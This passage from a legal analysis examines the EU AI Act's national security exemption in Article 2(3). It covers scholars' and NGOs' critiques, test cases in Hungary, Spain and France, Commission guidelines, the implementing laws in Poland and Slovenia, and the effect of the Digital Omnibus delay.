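Article 2(3) exempts systems only from the AI Act, so other laws still apply. Vogiatzoglou, who agrees that the clause arguably contradicts the Court of Justice's rulings, thinks data protection law will limit its effect. Only systems that process no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU, fall outside that law by their nature. Data protection law also excludes national security, but on her reading of the rulings, a service that analyses a phone company's records remains subject to that law and to the Charter.

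That would cover a great deal, because so much of the data that interests security services starts out with companies. But her reading may be somewhat generous, because the Court was considering laws that forced companies to keep customer data. It is less obvious that EU law still covers every later use of such data by an agency that obtained it in some other way.

Data protection law also works differently from the AI Act. Day and colleagues point out that a system that breaks data protection or anti-discrimination law remains illegal even if the AI Act doesn't ban it. But they add that these laws don't list prohibited systems, so enforcing them usually takes litigation and a case-by-case assessment, which in their view has not worked well in the past. This criticism is in tension with their demand for a case-by-case test of national security. They could answer that their proposal would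 require the state to justify an exception, whereas under data protection law the person affected often has to discover the problem and start proceedings. But they don't explain who would conduct the test or when, and if it took place only in court after a complaint, it would have the weakness they criticise.

The other limit Vogiatzoglou describes is the unclear boundary between national and public security. EU law defines the two in similar terms, both referring to serious threats to a society's fundamental interests. She thinks the Court's distinction between them is difficult to apply in practice, and impossible for a developer to apply when it puts a product on the market. If a system also serves public security, it isn't exclusively for national security, and the Act applies.

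In law, doubt about the purpose should count against the exemption, especially as the Court interprets security exceptions strictly. But the agency first decides what to call its own work, usually in secret. Vogiatzoglou recognises this danger and expects that some governments may stretch the national security label to cover public security or even border management. The unclear boundary therefore limits the exemption only if a regulator or a court examines the use, and otherwise makes the exemption easier to abuse.

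Anton Ekker, a lawyer, makes the broader objection that national constitutions still bind states when the AI Act does not. This is plainly true, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security, binds them too. The objection also fits recital 24, which justifies the exemption partly by the "specific national rules" that already govern security work. The argument's strength varies from country to country, because it assumes that those rules exist and that someone enforces them.

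Rosamunde van Brakel responds to this kind of reassurance that such oversight comes after the harm. This is a good response because the AI Act's main contribution is preventive. A provider must test a high-risk system before selling it, and a police force must assess the effect on people's rights before using it. A constitutional court can strike down a surveillance programme years later, but by then a wrongly flagged person may have lost a job or spent time in custody. Her point doesn't hold everywhere. In the Netherlands, for example, an independent commission must approve some of the intelligence services' most intrusive powers before they use them, although reviewing whether a measure is lawful is different from testing whether the software works.

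"Rights-free" is therefore legally inaccurate. People keep their rights under national constitutions and the European Convention, and often under data protection law and the Charter. They do lose checks that would have taken place before anyone used the system on them. Vogiatzoglou thinks even that loss is modest, because the Act's requirements are basic and already contain many exceptions for the police. That view is reasonable for the high-risk duties, but less so for the bans, some of which have no equivalent in data protection law.

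### The Council of Europe's convention

Finally, the authors complain that the exemption set a precedent. They say it "tipped the scales" in favour of a "similarly broad and unjustified exemption" in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Negotiators finished the treaty's text in March 2024, three months after the deal on the AI Act, so the timing fits. But the authors don't show how the EU's text influenced the outcome. The United States and the United Kingdom also took part and had their own security interests.

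The two exemptions also differ more than Iwańska and her co-authors suggest. Under Article 3 of the convention, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou finds this exemption hard to justify, given that the European Convention on Human Rights has none. But she notes that the explanatory report lists the obligations that continue to apply, including those under the European Convention and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Neither Article 2(3) nor recital 24 contains a comparable reminder. In this respect the convention is closer to what Iwańska and her co-authors wanted, although it too leaves each state to judge its own conduct in the first instance.

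## How the exemption has been tested since the Act was adopted

Iwańska and her ECNL colleagues published their report for the European AI & Society Fund in August 2024, when the Act was already law. They wrote for the organisations that would have to work with it and the foundations that fund such work. Their chapter on Article 2 proposes one urgent legal challenge, followed by research, lobbying and test cases from 2025 onwards.

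### The plan of August 2024

The urgent task was to find a member state willing to ask the Court of Justice to annul Article 2 for infringing the Charter. A government can bring such a case without showing that the law affects it, whereas a campaign group would have to prove that the Act concerned it directly and individually, which is almost impossible with a general law. The deadline was two months after the Act's publication, in roughly September 2024. The report's timetable put this work in June and July, which had already passed when the report came out.

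They wrote that a challenge to the Article 2 exemption "might be a lost battle" because no country had firmly opposed the exemption in the negotiations, and they named no possible ally for it. They had more hope of a challenge to the exceptions for live face recognition, which Germany and Austria had both criticised, and they suggested that epicenter.works could raise the idea with the Austrian government.

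The research was to begin in 2025 with a map of the AI systems that governments buy or use exclusively for national security, and later cover products that companies sell for both security and other purposes. The authors expected secrecy to make this difficult and recommended working with investigative journalists. They left open which countries to start with. The lobbying would push for national laws that apply the AI Act's requirements to security work, since nothing in the exemption stops a government from regulating its own services more strictly.

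In the test cases, campaigners would sue in selected countries and try to persuade a national court to refer questions about the exemption's scope to the Court of Justice. This route remained open after September 2024, and a national court can also ask the Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid. But bringing a case normally requires a claimant who knows that an agency used a particular system and can show that it affected them, which is why the mapping matters so much. ECNL offered to help lead a group preparing cases, and the first lawsuits were scheduled for 2026 or later.

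Litigation could also strengthen governments' position if the Court upheld the exemption in Article 2(3), a risk the chapter does not discuss. Iwańska and her co-authors say the exemption conflicts with the Court's "established jurisprudence", but the Court has not ruled on Article 2(3).

### Hungary, Spain and France

Ashwin Prabu and Marlena Wisniak, who also work at ECNL, began the mapping in February 2026 with *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026). They discuss programmes that governments have defended on national security grounds and others that governments might defend that way. They don't identify a case in which a government expressly relied on Article 2(3).

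Hungary is their most serious example of a possible breach of the Act. They write that Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and used face recognition against protesters. They date this to "earlier this year", but the Hungarian parliament passed the ban in March 2025. The Act's prohibitions had been in force since February 2025, so the Act applied, and Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption at the time of their article.

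Prabu and Wisniak say that the Hungarian measures "may be a direct breach" of Article 5. That depends on whether the police search live images. If they do, Article 5 lets them look only for suspects of certain serious crimes, which do not include attending a forbidden march. If they search recordings afterwards, Article 5's ban does not apply, and the Act's duties for such searches do not begin until December 2027. Article 26 will then forbid untargeted searches with no link to a criminal offence, but a government that makes attendance an offence has arguably created that link.

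Prabu and Wisniak add that Hungary could "easily" justify these practices by claiming national security. Hungary could make that claim but would struggle to defend it in court. Identifying people who defy a ban on a march is law enforcement, and it is hard to see how a Pride march could seriously destabilise the country, as the Court of Justice's standard requires.

ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union have urged the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Hungary, which could lead to a case before the Court of Justice. This could be a better test than a private lawsuit, because the Commission does not need to find an individual victim. If Hungary used Article 2(3) as a defence, the Court would have to decide whether it applied.

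In Spain, the government did invoke national security, but the dispute predates the Act. In 2018 Civio, a civil society organisation, requested the source code of BOSCO, a system introduced in 2017 that determines who receives help with electricity bills. Prabu and Wisniak report that the government refused on national security grounds and that in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected this argument and ordered the government to provide access.

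They treat BOSCO as a sign of how governments may abuse Article 2(3). However, the exemption would not cover BOSCO even if Spain introduced it today, because its purpose is to distribute a welfare benefit. The government cited national security to keep the code secret, and could try the same argument with a system the Act fully covers. It is also unclear whether BOSCO would count as AI, since the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

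The case is better evidence that governments use the national security label for matters that have little to do with spying or terrorism. It also shows that a court can examine and reject such a claim, though here that took seven years. Similarly, Serbia's government cited national security when it refused to show the country's equality commissioner the algorithm behind a 2021 law on social services. Serbia is not an EU member, so the AI Act does not bind its government.

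France's intelligence algorithms are the clearest example of a use the exemption was meant to cover. A 2015 law gave the state broad powers to analyse large sets of metadata, such as records of who contacted whom, for signs of terrorism. According to Prabu and Wisniak, the authorities have since extended the monitoring to websites, messaging apps and web searches. A 2024 law authorised an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference, a threat the parliamentary intelligence committee called "omnipresent and lasting".

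The declared purpose of these algorithms is national security, so Article 2(3) very probably excludes them from the Act. Yet the exemption may make little practical difference, because intelligence work is not on the high-risk list and none of the bans obviously covers the analysis of metadata. The case law on privacy is more useful. Prabu and Wisniak ask whether rulings about electronic communications can extend to AI systems, and the Court has already partly answered that question for this kind of programme. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it considered the automated analysis allowed by the French law of 2015 and set much the same conditions for it as for the blanket retention of records.

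Passenger screening is a less certain case. Prabu and Wisniak say French travel authorities have used risk assessments from the company Idemia since 2016 to flag travellers based on their routes or how they paid. They fear that governments will classify such tools as national security systems and so avoid a fundamental rights impact assessment. But the EU directive on passenger records allows screening for serious crime as well as terrorism, and a system that screens for both is not exclusively for national security.

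For the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French government authorised cameras with software to detect "abnormal behaviour" in crowds. Officials justified this on grounds of public security, not national security. The Act entered into force during the Games, but its bans did not apply until February 2025. ECNL and other groups had warned that the Act prohibited the cameras. This is doubtful, because the ban on live biometric systems concerns identifying people, and software can detect a sudden movement in a crowd without identifying anyone. Prabu and Wisniak think governments could use similar justifications for future surveillance, but the exemption would not apply if a government again relied on public security.

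### How the Commission draws the line

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices support several of these conclusions. The Commission uses the Court's definition of national security and gives road safety and the administration of justice as examples outside it. It says the Act applies to any use of AI for law enforcement, which would include the Hungarian police searches. It also suggests that the Act applies to a joint search by police and an intelligence service, a case that recital 24 leaves open.

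The guidelines extend the exemption to private companies that a member state has "entrusted" with security tasks. On this reading, the exemption would cover a contractor that ran live face recognition for an intelligence agency, but not a port operator that started looking for foreign agents on its own initiative.

The guidelines also place Europol and Frontex within the Act. This partly answers Korff's concern about data passing between EU agencies and national security services, because at least one side of the exchange has to follow the Act's rules. But Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in European policing and border control, points out that the EU's large databases are exempt until 2030.

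The Commission sides with the governments on the main point in dispute. It quotes the Court's statement that a measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", but in its own examples the exemption applies as soon as the purpose is national security. An agency does not have to show that its use of AI is necessary or proportionate. This part of the guidelines also does not explain who should check that the stated purpose is the real one. Critics can therefore cite an official definition against a government that interprets the term too broadly, but without a test to apply case by case.

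Iwańska and her co-authors had urged campaigners to press for narrow exceptions in these guidelines, though they gave this advice in their chapter on the prohibitions, not the one on Article 2.

### National laws in Poland and Slovenia

The 2024 plan depended on governments choosing to regulate their own security services. Poland has done very little of this. Its implementing law, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), does not apply to national defence, to national security matters involving the special services, or to the work of the two military intelligence services. It separately excludes every system covered by Article 2(3).

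The Polish exclusion refers partly to particular agencies, whereas the EU exemption depends on purpose. This could cause problems with the Internal Security Agency, which both investigates crimes and gathers intelligence. The EU Act applies directly to its criminal investigations, and a Polish law cannot remove the Act's duties. But if Polish courts read the exclusion as covering everything the agency does, Poland's new AI regulator might have no power to enforce those duties. A court could avoid this by limiting the exclusion to the agency's national security work.

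The Polish law makes the prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the special services if there is one, responsible for checking how those services use AI. This goes further than the EU Act, which requires no oversight of exempt systems. But the person checking the services also runs them or answers for them politically, so this oversight falls short of the independent review in the Court's 2020 ruling. The provision also does not say what standards the prime minister should apply.

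There has been little time to see how this works. Most of the law took effect on 11 August 2026, with complaints possible from October, according to *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026). *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) had reported earlier that the regulator could start work in November.

In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the digital rights group Danes je nov dan proposes much stricter rules for Slovenia, whose Council presidency first added national security to the draft Act. The group accepts that the Treaty makes national security a national responsibility but argues that states must still act proportionately. It wants the government to adopt a protocol that narrowly defines when AI use counts as national security and separates it from criminal investigation. This would limit an agency's freedom to label its own work as national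 security.

The group also wants a public register of all AI systems in the public sector, including those for national security, and a way to suspend a system immediately if it violates people's rights. The Slovenian government would probably reject the register, since even the police can keep their entries in the EU database from public view. A confidential register that an independent body could inspect would have a better chance. The campaigners' proposals show what a stricter national law might contain, but Slovenia has not agreed to them.

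### What the delay to December 2027 changes

The Digital Omnibus left Article 2(3) unchanged but made the exemption harder to test by postponing the high-risk duties. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), described the postponement as the most consequential change. In the preamble, the European Union's legislators explained that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they did not present the delay as a concession to security agencies.

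Prabu and Wisniak recommend challenging governments that misuse the exemption to avoid the high-risk duties, but most such cases will have to wait until those duties apply. Suppose a government buys software to assess travellers, calls it a national security system and refuses to carry out an impact assessment. The duty to assess such software doesn't begin until December 2027. Before then, the government doesn't need the exemption to justify its refusal, so a court would have no reason to decide whether Article 2(3) applied. For systems already in public use, the wait may last until August 2030.

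The delay also affects the mapping. Iwańska and her co-authors had planned to study products with both security and other uses once the main duties took effect in 2026. One source would have been the public part of the EU database of high-risk systems, but companies now have much less reason to enter their systems in it before the end of 2027.

Until then, the prohibited practices offer the best chance to test the exemption. A ban that binds everyone would be the most suitable, such as the ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. If a company built such a database for an intelligence service, whether it had broken the law could depend on the exemption. With live face recognition, a government could avoid the question of whether the exemption applies by arguing that the ban covers only law enforcement.

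But someone would have to discover the database, and a regulator or claimant would have to act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them. The bans had been enforceable for only about six months of that year, and responsibility for them was split among many national bodies. The lack of cases about the exemption is therefore little evidence of how often governments rely on it. Statewatch expects substantial litigation in the coming years and lists the scope of the exemption among the points where the Act appears to conflict with existing EU law.

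### Iwańska's seat on the Advisory Forum

Iwańska now has a formal role advising on how the EU applies the Act. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) announced on 7 July that she had won a place on the Forum, which the Commission created in June. In her 2024 report, she called for civil society groups to coordinate their nominations and for funders to support the members chosen.

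The Forum has 174 members, of whom 36 represent organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL considers 36 too few, since the Act requires a balance between civil society, academia and business. It also complains that the selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the Forum had no say while the EU was negotiating the Omnibus and preparing guidelines on high-risk systems. In July the Forum still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs.

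Under Article 67, the Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can set up working groups, and it can write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the Board requests them. It cannot change Article 2(3), inspect a security service's software or bring a case. Changing the guidelines on prohibited practices is more realistic, because the Commission has promised to review them regularly. Iwańska could argue for a rule in the guidelines on who verifies that a system's purpose is really national security, but she would need support from other members and a Commission willing to ask for the advice. ECNL's announcement does not mention national security.
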